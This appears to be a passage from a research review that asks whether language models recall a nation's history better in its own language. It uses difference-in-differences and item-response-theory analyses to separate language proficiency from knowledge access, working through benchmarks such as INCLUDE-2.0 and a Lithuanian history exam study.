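| Hupkes and Bogoychev | Popular local-language Wikipedia pages | Short answer, exact match | The original, for most languages |
| Ying and colleagues | Local versions of everyday questions | Short answer from a list | The original in Chinese and Indonesian, English by a little in Persian |
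| Romanou and colleagues | Exams and licence tests in the local language | Four options | The original for commercial models, English for most open ones |

The source of the questions determines which facts get into the test. Drawing them from lists on English Wikipedia favours facts that English text covers, and drawing them from popular pages on Bengali Wikipedia does the same for Bengali. Two careful teams could therefore test the same model on the same country and reach opposite conclusions about which language makes its history easier to recall.

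Translation errors also favour the language in which the questions were first written, as in the Lithuanian study. When Hupkes and Bogoychev replaced human translations with machine translations, the three best models scored 4 to 6 points lower on average, a drop about as large as the mother tongue effect.

Within a single test, the clearest difference is between strong and weak models, because every model gets the same questions and translations. In *INCLUDE-2.0* the strong models score higher in the original language and most weaker ones in English. The weaker models probably lose so many marks through poor command of the local language that any advantage in recall disappears.

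The amount of text in a language has a similar effect, and Hindi is an example. On XNationQA, GPT-4 did worst in Hindi on both history topics. In *MultiLoKo*, Hindi was an exception to the mother tongue effect, with better scores in English. But *L3Cube-IndicQuest v2* (2026), a test of knowledge in Indian languages, reports that Gemma 4 31B scored 66.9% in Hindi and 62.2% in English. In the first version of that test, every model had scored higher in English than in any Indian language. Most Indian languages still trail English, though, and the Hindi results may not apply to them.

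*NaijaFacts* (2026) tests models on facts about Nigeria, with questions in Hausa, Igbo, Yorùbá and Nigerian Pidgin. Letting the models answer in English changed their average accuracy by less than 2 points in every language. This rules out difficulty in writing the answer as the main problem, at least for these models. *NaijaFacts* goes too far in concluding that a model which fails in Yorùbá does not know the fact, because the question was still in Yorùbá and the model might have recalled the fact if asked in English.

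*When Language Shapes Thought* (2025) found that almost all the models it tested did better on Chinese and Korean questions in the original language than in English translation. This was true even of Llama 3 models, which mostly replied in English. The language of the question therefore seems to matter more than the language of the reply.

### Why a raw gap cannot settle the question

Suppose that asking in Lithuanian helps a model recall the answers to an extra 6% of questions about Lithuania, but that it misreads enough Lithuanian questions to lose 6 points. It will score the same in Lithuanian and English, and a researcher may conclude that the language makes no difference to recall. If a newer version reads Lithuanian perfectly but recalls history no better, it will score 6 points higher in Lithuanian than in English.

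Models commonly do worse in languages they handle less well, and the loss is often large. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) reports that on culture-agnostic questions every model it tested did better in English than in any of 13 local languages, including Chinese and French. A higher score in English on history questions may therefore only reflect better performance in English generally. A higher score in the local language is also hard to interpret, since Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 5.6 points higher in the original languages of *INCLUDE-2.0* even on the region-agnostic questions. To tell whether either difference is specific to national history, a researcher has to know how the same model does in the same two languages on questions unrelated to the nation.

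## How can a test separate knowledge of a nation from skill in its language?

A test can measure a model's skill in Lithuanian by asking it questions unrelated to Lithuania, such as school physics, in both Lithuanian and English. If the model scores 10 points lower in Lithuanian on both physics and Lithuanian history, the language probably explains the loss on history too. If it scores only 4 points lower on history, the most likely reason is that it recalls facts about Lithuania better when asked in Lithuanian, which partly offsets its weaker language skill.

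### Four scores and two gaps

The comparison needs four scores, because there are two kinds of question and two languages. The scores in this table are invented.

| Questions | In Lithuanian | In English | Lithuanian minus English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culture-agnostic (physics) | 70% | 80% | −10 |
| Culture-specific (Lithuanian history) | 62% | 66% | −4 |

The gap on culture-agnostic questions is the language-proficiency gap. Physics is the same in every country, so a model that knows it should lose marks in Lithuanian only because of the language. The raw gap on culture-specific questions mixes language skill with recall. The difference between them is the knowledge-access gap:

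knowledge-access gap = raw gap − language-proficiency gap = −4 − (−10) = +6.

Statisticians call this a difference-in-differences. It removes a disturbance that affects two groups equally, which here is the model's poor Lithuanian.

Despite the positive result, this model still scores 4 points higher on Lithuanian history in English than in Lithuanian, so the result is no reason for a pupil to ask in Lithuanian. It matters to the developer, who could expect Lithuanian to score about 6 points higher than English if the model read both languages equally well.

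The knowledge-access gap also does not measure how much the model knows. If the model never learned a fact, it loses a mark in both languages, which does not affect the raw gap. A model could therefore know almost nothing about Lithuania and have a knowledge-access gap of zero.

### Why percentage points are not enough

The subtraction works only if weak Lithuanian lowers the model's history score as much as its physics score. The drops may differ in percentage points, because the effect of the same loss of skill depends on how hard the questions are.

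Exam designers deal with this through item response theory, which places the ability of each candidate and the difficulty of each question on one scale. In the simplest version, the one-parameter model,

P(correct) = σ(ability − difficulty), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

A candidate whose ability equals the difficulty of a question has a 50% chance of getting it right. One more unit of ability raises the chance to 73%, and two units raise it to 88%.

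Suppose that reading Lithuanian instead of English lowers a model's ability by one unit on every question. If it gets 90% of the physics questions right in English, it will get 77% right in Lithuanian. If the history questions are harder and it gets 60% right in English, it will get 36% right in Lithuanian. Subtracting the 13-point loss in physics from the 24-point loss in history would give an 11-point knowledge-access gap in favour of English, although the model recalls history equally well in both languages.

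Working with log-odds avoids this. Rearranging the formula gives

ln(P/(1 − P)) = ability − difficulty,

and for one question in two languages the difficulty cancels:

log-odds in Lithuanian − log-odds in English = ability in Lithuanian − ability in English.

A researcher can compare the gap between languages on easy questions with the gap on hard ones, but only if each translated question is exactly as difficult as the original.

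### Thirteen languages, about 80 models

*The Masked Advantage* applies this method to about 80 models and 13 languages, including Chinese, French, Polish and Nepali. Its 2,058 culture-agnostic questions come from Global-MMLU, a translation of an English test of school and university subjects. The culture-specific questions come from regional exams and similar sources in the local languages, and Claude Sonnet 4 translated them into English. They cover history, laws, food, religion and festivals, but the paper gives no separate result for history.

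For each language, the researchers gave every model four ability values, one for each cell of the two-by-two table. Each question had one difficulty value, which was the same in every language. A program then adjusted these values until the predicted probabilities fitted the models' right and wrong answers as closely as possible.

The language-proficiency gap averaged −0.79, in favour of English. A gap of that size would lower a model's score from 75% in English to 58% in the local language. The raw gap on culture-specific questions was sometimes positive and sometimes negative. Weighting the paper's averages for four language groups by the number of languages in each gives a mean raw gap of about −0.04 and a mean knowledge-access gap of about +0.75. The knowledge-access gap favoured the local language in 98% of model-language pairs.

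The raw gap is +0.48 for Chinese and averages −0.27 for Telugu and Nepali. Judged by that gap alone, Chinese would be the better language for questions about China, and English for questions about Nepal. But the language-proficiency gap is −0.44 for Chinese and −1.22 for Telugu and Nepali. Subtracting it from the raw gap leaves knowledge-access gaps that are almost the same, at +0.92 for Chinese and +0.95 for Telugu and Nepali. According to *The Masked Advantage*, the models' weak Telugu and Nepali hide a knowledge-access advantage that is visible in Chinese.

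The 98% is weaker evidence than it sounds because all the models answered the same questions, and only 75 culture-specific questions are in Polish and 73 in Japanese. With so few questions, a few unusual ones or bad translations would shift the gap in the same direction for nearly every model.

### Translation losses that add up

A more serious objection is that *The Masked Advantage* translated its two kinds of question in opposite directions. The culture-agnostic questions began in English and the culture-specific ones in the local language, so any damage from translation would affect the culture-agnostic questions in the local language and the culture-specific questions in English.

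Let p be the true language-proficiency gap and k the true knowledge-access gap. Let t₁ be the loss from translating the culture-agnostic questions and t₂ the loss from translating the culture-specific ones. The measured gaps are then

language-proficiency gap = p − t₁,

raw gap = p + k + t₂,

and their difference is k + t₁ + t₂. The translation losses do not cancel. They add up, and both make the local language look better for recall than it is.

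To make t₂ more reliable, the researchers hired native speakers to rate the English version of each culture-specific question, and kept only those that preserved the meaning and could be answered from the English alone. The raters found serious errors in 0% of the Telugu questions and 7% of the Nepali ones, with the other languages in between. They also confirmed that each remaining question needed local knowledge. But they did not check the translations of the culture-agnostic questions, so t₁ depends on the quality of Global-MMLU.

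Bad translations probably can't explain the whole result. For a model that scores 70% on sound four-option questions, translation would have to ruin nearly a fifth of the questions in each direction to produce a gap of 0.75. Lin, Liu and Li (2026), in *The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar*, found much smaller losses for one pair of languages. They translated Chinese versions of English test questions back into English, and three OpenAI models scored about 2 points lower on the back-translations than on the originals. They also sampled 228 Chinese questions from another translated test and found two, both in world history, that were entirely different from their supposed English originals.

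A correct translation can still change a question's difficulty. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, studied this in Global-MMLU with 103 models and 400 questions in seven languages. After allowing for some languages being harder overall, they found that an average of 31.8% of the questions were significantly easier or harder than in English. The share was 69% in Swahili. Difficulty was also less stable in the humanities, social sciences and business than in science and medicine. Shifts in both directions should largely cancel over 2,058 questions, but may not over 75. A loss that affects every question equally would not show up in this analysis, because it would look as if the language were harder overall.

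*INCLUDE-2.0* and *The Masked Advantage* together offer some evidence that strong models tend to do better in the language in which a question was first written, even if it concerns no country in particular. The region-agnostic questions in *INCLUDE-2.0* were first written in the local languages, and three of the four commercial models scored higher on them in those languages than in English. The culture-agnostic questions in *The Masked Advantage* were first written in English, and all four commercial models scored higher in English than in each of the other languages. The two sets of models are closely related, and GPT-5.4-mini belongs to both.

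Either translation loss or memorisation would explain this pattern. The English originals of Global-MMLU have been online for years, as have many of the local exams. A model that has memorised some of each will do better in English on the culture-agnostic questions and in the local language on the culture-specific ones, which would also produce a positive knowledge-access gap.

### What guessing does to the subtraction

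The one-parameter model does not account for guessing. It predicts that a very weak language model's accuracy will approach zero, but on questions with four options it approaches 25%. If a language model already scores close to 25% in English, its score cannot fall much further in another language, which researchers call a floor effect.

Suppose a model loses one unit of ability on every question in the local language and has no special access to local facts in that language. If it guesses whenever it doesn't know the answer, its accuracy might fall from 85% to 70% on easy culture-agnostic questions and from 50% to 37% on hard culture-specific ones. A statistical fit that ignores guessing would estimate these losses at about 0.9 and 0.5 units, and the difference between them would produce a false knowledge-access gap of +0.4.

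The researchers excluded models that scored 35% or less on any set of questions. That removes the worst cases, although the model in this example, at 37%, would still pass. The distortion also depends on the culture-specific questions being harder, and it is much smaller for models with high scores. The usual remedy is a model with a guessing parameter c, such as

P(correct) = c + (1 − c) × σ(ability − difficulty),

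with c set to 0.25 for four options. Repeating the analysis with this formula would take little work and would show how much of the +0.75 remains.

### Right in one language, wrong in the other

In *INCLUDE-2.0*, every question was originally in the local language, and GPT-5.5 translated it into English. In the same notation, the language-proficiency gap is p + t₁ and the raw gap is p + k + t₂, so their difference is k + t₂ − t₁. Any loss common to both kinds of question cancels. The estimate is still wrong if local questions translate worse than the others, but this is a better starting point than a test in which the losses add up.

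Romanou and colleagues first sort each model's answers into four outcomes. The table shows the percentage for each outcome on questions that depend on a region, which here include the region-conditional ones. The shares for "both" and "neither" were calculated from the published accuracies, and the last row shows what blind guessing would give.

| Model | Right in both | Only in the original language | Only in English | Right in neither |
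|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65 | 14 | 4 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 65 | 12 | 4 | 19 |
| Gemma 4-31B | 53 | 12 | 8 | 27 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 20 | 13 | 24 | 43 |
| Blind guessing | 6 | 19 | 19 | 56 |

A wrong answer in both languages is the best sign here that the model lacks the fact. A right answer in only one language suggests that the model has the fact but can't always recall it, although luck accounts for some of these cases. The questions that Gemini 3.5 Flash gets right only in the original language outnumber those it gets right only in English by more than three to one. Llama 3.1-8B gets more questions right only in English than only in the original language.

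These differences are too large and regular to be due to chance. Romanou and colleagues tested each combination of model and language separately. For the commercial models, 210 of 355 combinations showed a significant difference, and 208 of those favoured the original language. For the open models, 855 of 1,800 showed one, and 674 of those favoured English.

Romanou and colleagues then ask whether models lose regional facts in particular when the question is not in English. They take the questions that a model answers correctly in English and calculate the share that it gets wrong in the original language. They do this for regional and for region-agnostic questions, and subtract one share from the other:

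extra regional loss = share lost on regional questions − share lost on region-agnostic questions.

Qwen 3-32B has the largest extra loss, at 5.8 points. It loses 32.7% of its correct English answers on regional questions and 26.9% on region-agnostic ones. For the commercial models, the extra loss ranges from −1.5 to +0.9 points. The models' difficulty outside English is therefore mostly general rather than specific to regional facts.

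Guessing could account for even the 5.8 points. Qwen 3-32B scores 71.6% in English on region-agnostic questions and 56.6% on regional ones. If it guesses blindly whenever it doesn't know, lucky guesses make up about 13% of its correct answers on region-agnostic questions and 26% on regional ones. The model usually won't get a lucky answer right again in another language, so harder questions will show a larger loss even if it recalls regional facts equally well in both languages.

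This measure counts only answers that a model gives in English but not in the original language. It excludes answers that the model gives only in the original language, where any advantage of the local language would show, so its results need not conflict with *The Masked Advantage*.

### An estimate from the published averages

To count both directions, one can apply the two-by-two method to the average accuracies that Romanou and colleagues publish for each type of question. The figures below are calculated from those averages, and Romanou and colleagues do not report them. Each advantage is the score in the original language minus the score in English, in percentage points. The surplus is that advantage minus the advantage on region-agnostic questions.

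| Model | Advantage, region-agnostic | Advantage, region-anchored | Advantage, region-embedded | Surplus, region-anchored | Surplus, region-embedded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +5.6 | +4.7 | +11.9 | −0.9 | +6.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | +2.7 | +3.6 | +9.1 | +0.9 | +6.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +1.0 | +1.1 | +6.2 | +0.1 | +5.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −1.1 | −1.0 | +6.8 | +0.1 | +7.9 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | −16.3 | −19.2 | −5.9 | −2.9 | +10.4 |

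Asking in the original language helps the four commercial models no more with region-anchored facts, which English reference works also record, than with questions about no region. Gemini 3.5 Flash, for example, gains 4.7 points on region-anchored facts but gains more on questions about no region. On region-embedded facts, which appear mainly in local sources, the models gain 5 to 8 points more than they do on questions about no region.

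A model was probably trained on accounts of the partitions of Poland in many languages, so it can answer questions about them in any of those languages. Its training text may cover a village uprising only in Polish. Questions about the uprising may then be easier for the model to answer in Polish, because they contain the same names and phrases as that text.

The surplus for Llama 3.1-8B is the largest in the table and the least trustworthy. The model scores 35.4% on region-embedded questions in English, so blind guessing in the original language would lower its score by only 10.4 points. On region-agnostic questions, its score drops by 16.3 points. The model would therefore show a surplus of +5.9 on region-embedded questions even if it guessed blindly on them in the original language.

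The commercial models score far above chance, so they don't have this problem, and converting their scores to log-odds barely changes the pattern. The surplus on region-embedded questions is about +0.23 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and +0.27 for GPT-5.5, and on region-anchored questions it is +0.02 and +0.12. Even the larger figures are only about a third of the average gap in *The Masked Advantage*. The comparison is loose because the models, languages and questions differ, but if translation losses had inflated that gap, we would expect a smaller estimate here.

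Translation could still produce the surplus if it damages local terms more than others. *CulturALL* (2026), a test of everyday tasks in different cultures, reports accuracy about 8 points lower with English translations than with the original prompts, and suggests that translation loses some of the cultural context. Its comparison includes no culture-agnostic questions, so it cannot distinguish poor translation from better recall in the original language.

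The similar surpluses of the four commercial models do not settle the matter, because all four answered the same translated questions. GPT-5.5 seems unlikely to have gained much from writing the translations, since its surplus is almost identical to Gemini 3.5 Flash's. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for AI agents, tested for such an advantage directly. One model did only 0.29 points better than expected on tasks it had translated itself, while both models tested did about 4 points worse on the weaker set of translations.

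The averages cover all subjects, not only history, and may include slightly different languages for each type of question. Because Romanou and colleagues plan to release the models' answers to individual questions, other researchers could repeat the calculation for history alone, one language at a time. Native speakers could first remove the badly translated questions.

### Lithuanian against English

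The same subtraction works on Kostiuk and colleagues' scores, with general history in place of physics. Both kinds of question were originally written in Lithuanian, so a translation loss common to both should cancel out. The table gives the Lithuanian score minus the English score in percentage points, and the last column is again calculated from the published figures.

| Model | National history | General history | Difference |
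|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 70b | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| Qwen2.5 72b | −6 | −3 | −3 |
| Llama 3.1 8b | −10 | −11 | +1 |
| Llama 3 8b | −17 | −24 | +7 |
| Mistral Nemo 12b | −11 | −21 | +10 |
| Llama 3.2 3b | −15 | −31 | +16 |
| Qwen2.5 7b | −17 | −34 | +17 |

The three large models show no sign of better access to Lithuanian history when tested in Lithuanian. Their differences of 0 to −3 points could easily come from chance and rounding. Four of the five small models have differences of 7 to 17 points, but this may not mean that their weak Lithuanian hides a good deal of knowledge about Lithuania.

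Floor effects probably explain most of this. In English, Qwen2.5 7b scores 83% on general history and 64% on national history, which is 58 and 39 points above chance. Suppose it misreads a fixed share of the Lithuanian questions and guesses on those. Its general history score is 34 points lower in Lithuanian, so that share must be about 59%. Misreading the same share of national history questions would lower that score by 23 points, but it fell by 17. The surplus therefore shrinks from 17 points (34 − 17) to about 6 (23 − 17). The same correction reduces the surplus of Llama 3.2 3b from 16 points to about 4, and leaves all eight models between −4 and +6. With about 275 questions in each half, differences of that size could easily be chance.

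The correction depends on how weak Lithuanian lowers a model's scores. If it reduces the model's ability evenly on every question instead of making some questions unreadable, the correction should use log-odds, and the surplus of Qwen2.5 7b remains large on that scale. The scores can't show which assumption is better. The choice hardly matters for the commercial models in *INCLUDE-2.0*, because their surplus on region-embedded questions stays positive under both assumptions.

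General history is also an imperfect control. It should measure only how well a model reads Lithuanian, but it also requires knowledge of other countries, and much of what a model has read about Churchill or the French Revolution is in English. If asking in English helps the model recall those facts, the gap between its English and Lithuanian scores on general history is too large, and subtracting it makes Lithuanian look better for national history than it is. Lithuanian spelling may add to the problem, because Lithuanian texts traditionally adapt foreign names, and a model with weak Lithuanian may not recognise Churchill as Čerčilis.

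Physics or mathematics questions from the same country's exams would be a better control. *EXAMS* is of little use for this because no more than 43 of its Lithuanian questions are about geology and the rest are about history. Thellmann and colleagues measured language skill with Belebele, a reading test that supplies a passage with every question. Belebele requires less outside knowledge than a school exam, but reading a passage may require different vocabulary from recalling the name of a treaty.

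### Holding the facts fixed

All of these comparisons use one set of questions to correct another. A researcher can avoid that by keeping the required facts the same and changing only the task.

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) do this for Korean exam questions in *KLEAR*. They list the facts that a question requires, then have a language model write harder questions that need the same facts but more judgement in applying them. Using the list reduced the share of new questions that required outside knowledge from 20.4% to 1.9%. After checks by people and a language model, 287 questions remained.

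As the questions got harder, the share of the three Korean models' errors that came from misapplying facts rather than lacking them rose from 37% on the original questions to 77% on the hardest versions. When Kim and colleagues supplied the facts along with the hardest questions, seven of the eight models tested still got 6% to 37% of the questions wrong. A low score on a demanding history exam may therefore reflect poor reasoning as well as missing knowledge, as some of the mistakes on the Polish exam also suggest.

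*KLEAR* is entirely in Korean, so it cannot separate knowledge from language. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026) comes closer. It compares how well a model answers from memory with how well it answers when given a passage, using passages in different languages. But the questions are always in English, so the test can measure how well a model understands a Lithuanian text, for example, but not whether it remembers more when asked in Lithuanian.

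Researchers who train their own models can control what those models read. For *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026), researchers invented 2,048 starting facts about made-up entities and added documents about them to the training text. They therefore know exactly how often each fact appeared in each language, and that the model could not have learned it from anything else on the web. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) tests real facts by continuing to train an English model on Persian text, with every mention of the tested people and things removed. The model could produce only a small fraction of its English knowledge in Persian, and facts related to Persian transferred much less often than general ones.

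This supports the idea that a fact stays tied to the language in which a model learned it. It also means that a country's own language is not always the best one for asking about its history. If a model has learned about an event in Iranian history only from English books, it may have more trouble recalling the event when asked in Persian.

A model may also have access to a fact in both languages but answer with lower confidence in one. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Gaps from a Statistical Viewpoint* (2025) cites the example of an Indian organisation's founding date, which Gemini 2.5 Flash gives correctly in Hindi but often gets wrong in Hebrew. Its Hebrew answers should scatter around the right date if the model only has lower confidence, but be consistently off if it lacks access to the fact. A single multiple-choice answer can't distinguish these cases, but asking the same question many times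 could.

For national history, a researcher could combine these ideas without training a model. They would ask each exam question in Lithuanian and in English, once on its own and once with the required facts supplied in the same language. If the model still scores lower in Lithuanian when given the facts, the gap comes from reading or reasoning. Any marks it gains when given the facts are marks it had lost through recall. The questions with facts supplied would serve as the control and, unlike physics questions, would use the same names, offices and treaties as the test.

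## Can shared history or culture explain the scores, and what explains them better?

Shared history explains at most a few points of the score differences between languages in the Lithuanian study, and possibly none. The amount of training text about a subject in the language of the question explains more, and experiments show that it is a cause. The choice of model matters even more. But the Lithuanian test had too few questions, and a set of languages too poorly suited to the purpose, to rule out the shared-context hypothesis.

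### What the hypothesis predicts

If the hypothesis is right, a related country's language should help more on national-history questions than on general-history ones. The subtraction that separates knowledge from language skill can test this:

surplus = (related languages − other languages, on national history) − (related languages − other languages, on general history).

Kostiuk and colleagues expected cultural, linguistic and historical similarity to raise scores, and they counted both the Nordic and the Baltic languages as related. One could also expect higher scores in Latvian and Estonian than in the Nordic languages, since the Soviet Union annexed Latvia and Estonia, as it did Lithuania, but not Sweden. Both comparisons have to leave out Lithuanian itself. In the two remaining Baltic languages, GPT-4o averages 87% on national history, the same as in the Nordic languages, while Qwen2.5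 72b averages 71%, compared with 75% in the Nordic languages.

The table shows the results of the subtraction for the published scores, in percentage points. "Related" means Latvian, Estonian, Danish, Finnish and Swedish, and "other" means English, Ukrainian and Arabic. "Baltic" means only Latvian and Estonian.

| Model | Related − other, national | Related − other, general | Surplus | Baltic − Nordic, national | Baltic − Nordic, general | Surplus |
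|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +2.2 | +0.5 | +1.7 | −0.3 | −2.0 | +1.7 |
| Qwen2.5 72b | −3.5 | −2.6 | −0.9 | −3.7 | −6.5 | +2.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70b | −0.9 | −0.2 | −0.7 | −2.2 | −2.2 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8b | −5.0 | −7.9 | +2.9 | −5.0 | −8.0 | +3.0 |
| Llama 3 8b | −5.6 | −7.8 | +2.2 | −5.7 | −7.8 | +2.2 |
| Mistral Nemo 12b | −5.8 | −9.2 | +3.4 | −1.2 | −8.0 | +6.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7b | −10.0 | −15.6 | +5.6 | −4.2 | −14.0 | +9.8 |
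| Llama 3.2 3b | −4.5 | −4.3 | −0.2 | −5.3 | −17.3 | +12.0 |

The three large models score between 0.9 points lower and 1.7 points higher for the related languages than for the others. English is a special case because models are trained on so much of it, but excluding it only shifts the range to between 0.2 points lower and 2.5 points higher.

Differences this small could easily be due to chance. Suppose a model gets 10% of the questions right in one of two languages but not in the other. With about 275 questions of each kind, the 95% margin on a surplus between those two languages is 1.96 × √(2 × 0.10/275), or about 5 points. Averaging over several languages reduces it to roughly 3 points, still larger than any large model's surplus in the table. The margin is wider for weaker models because their answers vary more from language to language.

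Some of the small models have much larger surpluses, but these come mostly from the floor effect. Llama 3.2 3b scores 33% on general history in both Latvian and Estonian, which is close to guessing. The correction used for Lithuanian against English assumes that a fixed share of the questions is unreadable. With the same correction here, the difference between related languages and the others is −1 to +2 points across all eight models, and the difference between the Baltic and Nordic languages is 0 to +5.

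Translation, rather than shared history, may explain that remaining lean towards the Baltic languages. Only the Nordic questions were translated through English, which could have garbled some Lithuanian names, and national-history questions presumably contain more such names than the other questions.

### Latvian against Estonian

The most suggestive evidence for the hypothesis comes from comparing Latvian with Estonian. The checkers rated the two translations about equally, yet all eight models show a surplus of 2 to 6 points for Latvian over Estonian. GPT-4o, for instance, scores 4 points higher in Latvian on national history and the same in both languages on general history.

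Parts of Latvia belonged to the Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth into the eighteenth century, so Latvian text may cover more of Lithuania's past. Latvian is also the only living language closely related to Lithuanian, whereas Estonian belongs to a different family. A model may therefore connect Latvian words with what it learned from Lithuanian text, even if Latvian writers never mentioned an event. DeepL may also have translated the national questions better into Latvian.

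The 4-point surplus may also be luck. It is about eleven questions out of 275, and all eight models answered the same 275 questions. Nine languages also make 36 pairs, and with that many, at least one will probably fit some theory by chance.

### Why the scores do not refute the hypothesis

The language groups matched Lithuanian history poorly. Kostiuk and colleagues classed Ukrainian as unrelated, although much of Ukraine once belonged to the Grand Duchy of Lithuania, and they classed Danish as related. They did not test Polish or Belarusian, the languages of the two countries that share the most history with Lithuania. Any benefit from shared history should be largest in those two languages.

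The hypothesis still lacks support if Ukrainian is counted as related. Ukrainian's surplus over Arabic is +1 point for GPT-4o, +2 for Qwen2.5 72b and −3 for Llama 3.1 70b. These differences are all within the margin of error, which is at least 5 points because each comparison uses only one pair of languages.

A more basic weakness is that the test didn't detect an advantage even for Lithuanian, which had a surplus over English of 0 to −3 points for the three large models. A country's own language should help at least as much as a neighbour's, so the test is unlikely to detect a smaller benefit from Danish. The questions may explain this result. In *INCLUDE-2.0*, strong models gained nothing extra from the original language on region-anchored facts, and many exam questions about Lithuania probably test such facts.

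The models with extra Nordic training provide little evidence either way, because most of them could barely answer exam questions of any kind. Their low scores would be expected whether or not Swedish historians write much about the Grand Duchy.

### A test that would decide

A better test would compare scores on different parts of Lithuanian history within one language. Researchers would sort the national-history questions by which neighbours took part in the events. Poland shares the history of the union, Belarus and Ukraine share that of the Statutes, and Latvia and Estonia share that of the 1940 annexation, while no neighbour shares the history of a dispute on the city council of interwar Kaunas.

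If the hypothesis is right, Polish will help most on questions about the union, and Latvian will help most on questions about 1940. Weak Polish would lower a model's scores on every group of questions, so it could not produce this pattern by itself. If Polish helped just as much on questions about the Kaunas council, shared history would not explain the benefit.

Each language would also need to be compared with one whose speakers don't share the history. Czech would be a good match for Polish, because the two languages are similar, Czech has plenty of text, and the Czech lands never belonged to the Commonwealth. Professional translators would translate the questions directly from Lithuanian into every language. The set would need many region-embedded questions, because those are the ones where language seems to matter.

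The test would need about 1,900 questions of each kind to cut the margin of error to 2 percentage points, if a model gets 10% of the questions right in only one language of a pair. That is seven times as many as the Lithuanian exams supplied. Pooling exams from several countries might be the only way to get enough questions.

### One language, sixteen countries

Spanish-speaking countries share a language and a colonial past, so if shared context gives a model one common body of knowledge, it should do so for them. Asking about them in Spanish rather than English should then help about equally for every country. Romanou and colleagues tested this for the 16 Spanish-speaking countries with at least 30 questions that depend on a region, averaging over 22 models. The table shows some of their results in percentage points.

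| Country | Questions | Spanish minus English | Difference from the Spanish average | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costa Rica | 106 | +2.3 | +2.2 | +0.7 to +3.8 |
| Cuba | 380 | +1.4 | +1.2 | +0.3 to +2.2 |
| Bolivia | 834 | +1.1 | +0.9 | +0.2 to +1.6 |
| Spain | 3,961 | +0.2 | 0.0 | −0.5 to +0.5 |
| Uruguay | 85 | −1.6 | −1.8 | −3.4 to −0.1 |
| Panama | 40 | −4.4 | −4.6 | −7.0 to −2.0 |

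The interval excludes zero for each of the five Latin American countries in the table. Chance would produce about one such result among 16 countries, so some of the variation is probably real. It is harder to attribute that variation to the countries' history or culture. Each country's questions come from different exams, and a result based on 40 questions from Panama may reflect one exam more than it reflects Panama. Bolivia's result is based on far more questions, but the difference is less than a point.

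The split is clearer for Chinese. Asking in Chinese rather than English raises scores by 3.6 points on questions from mainland China and lowers them by 1.2 on questions from Hong Kong. English has long been an official language in Hong Kong, so models have more English text about the city to learn from, although the exams differ here too.

These figures measure how much the choice of language helps, not how much a model knows about each country. But they are a good reason not to treat a score "in Spanish" as a score for the whole Spanish-speaking world. More than a third of the questions behind the Spanish figures come from Spain, so an average over all of them could hide poor performance on questions from Uruguay.

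### How often the text mentions a fact

Shared history can affect a model only through what people have written. Swedish can help a model answer a question about the Grand Duchy if Swedish text discusses it. A shared past is a reason to expect such text, but counting it would be more direct.

In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested OLMo-7B, a model whose training text is public, on 1,197 simple facts, such as the capital of France, in each of 12 languages. For every fact and language, they counted the training documents that contained both the subject and the answer. The probability of recalling a fact rose with the logarithm of this count, with a correlation of 0.93 across the languages, so going from 10 documents to 100 helped about as much as going from 100 to 1,000.

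The correlation is a general trend and is less reliable for predicting single facts. For each language, Liu and colleagues looked for the document count that best separated the facts the model recalled from those it did not. The best cut-off in English, 108 documents, sorted 82% of the facts correctly, while the best cut-off in Spanish sorted only 60% correctly.

The 83% accuracy in Arabic overstates how well the rule predicts recall. It implies about 200 mistakes, and in practically all of them the model recalled a fact that the rule predicted it would not. The rule probably predicted failure for nearly every fact in Arabic, in which case always predicting failure would do about as well.

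The model correctly recalled many facts in languages whose training text rarely mentioned them, including 384 in Catalan. Liu and colleagues attribute most of these to transfer from English. Script seemed to matter more than language family. Recall in Turkish, which uses the Latin alphabet but is unrelated to English, kept improving throughout training, while recall in Greek, a distant relative of English with its own alphabet, stopped improving early. On the rarer facts, scores in Ukrainian closely followed those in Russian, which suggests that facts also transfer between these two languages.

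Neighbouring countries often share a script and many words as well as a past, so a good score in a neighbour's language would not by itself suggest that shared history helped. Script may also explain why GPT-4o did worst in Arabic on Lithuanian history, since Arabic is the only one of the nine languages tested that is not written in Latin or Cyrillic letters.

The amount of text in a language and the amount of text about a country also have different effects. In *The Masked Advantage*, the language-proficiency gap shrinks as a language's resource level rises, with a correlation of 0.84 across 13 languages, but the knowledge-access gap shows no such trend (−0.30). More French text of any kind should make a model better at reading French, but the model needs text about a peasant revolt in Brittany to learn about it.

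### Changing the text on purpose

A correlation between frequency and recall does not show that frequency causes recall, because frequent facts may also be simpler or easier to guess. As Liu and colleagues acknowledge, showing causation requires changing the training text and seeing whether recall changes.

*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* reports such an experiment. The researchers further trained a small English model on different versions of a Persian text collection and tested it on 500 facts with five possible answers each. They chose wrong answers that were close to the right one.

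| Persian training text | Accuracy in Persian |
|---|---|
| None | 26.0% |
| Complete | 46.6% |
| Without sentences that contain both the subject and the answer | 40.0% |
| Without any sentence that mentions the subject | 32.4% |
| Without a similar amount of random text, keeping the facts | 47.2% |

Removing every sentence about the subjects lowered the score by 14 points, while removing almost as much random text did not lower it. This shows that text about a subject in a given language improves recall in that language, at least in a model of this size. The third row shows that sentences stating the fact outright are only part of the cause, and the model evidently learns a good deal from the surrounding text too.

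Frequent mentions of a name are not enough for a model to learn facts about the subject. When the researchers replaced the removed sentences with neutral ones that contained the subject's name but no facts, accuracy fell further, to 28.0%. If this holds for larger models, Swedish web pages that only list Vilnius as a flight destination will not help a model answer questions about Lithuanian history.

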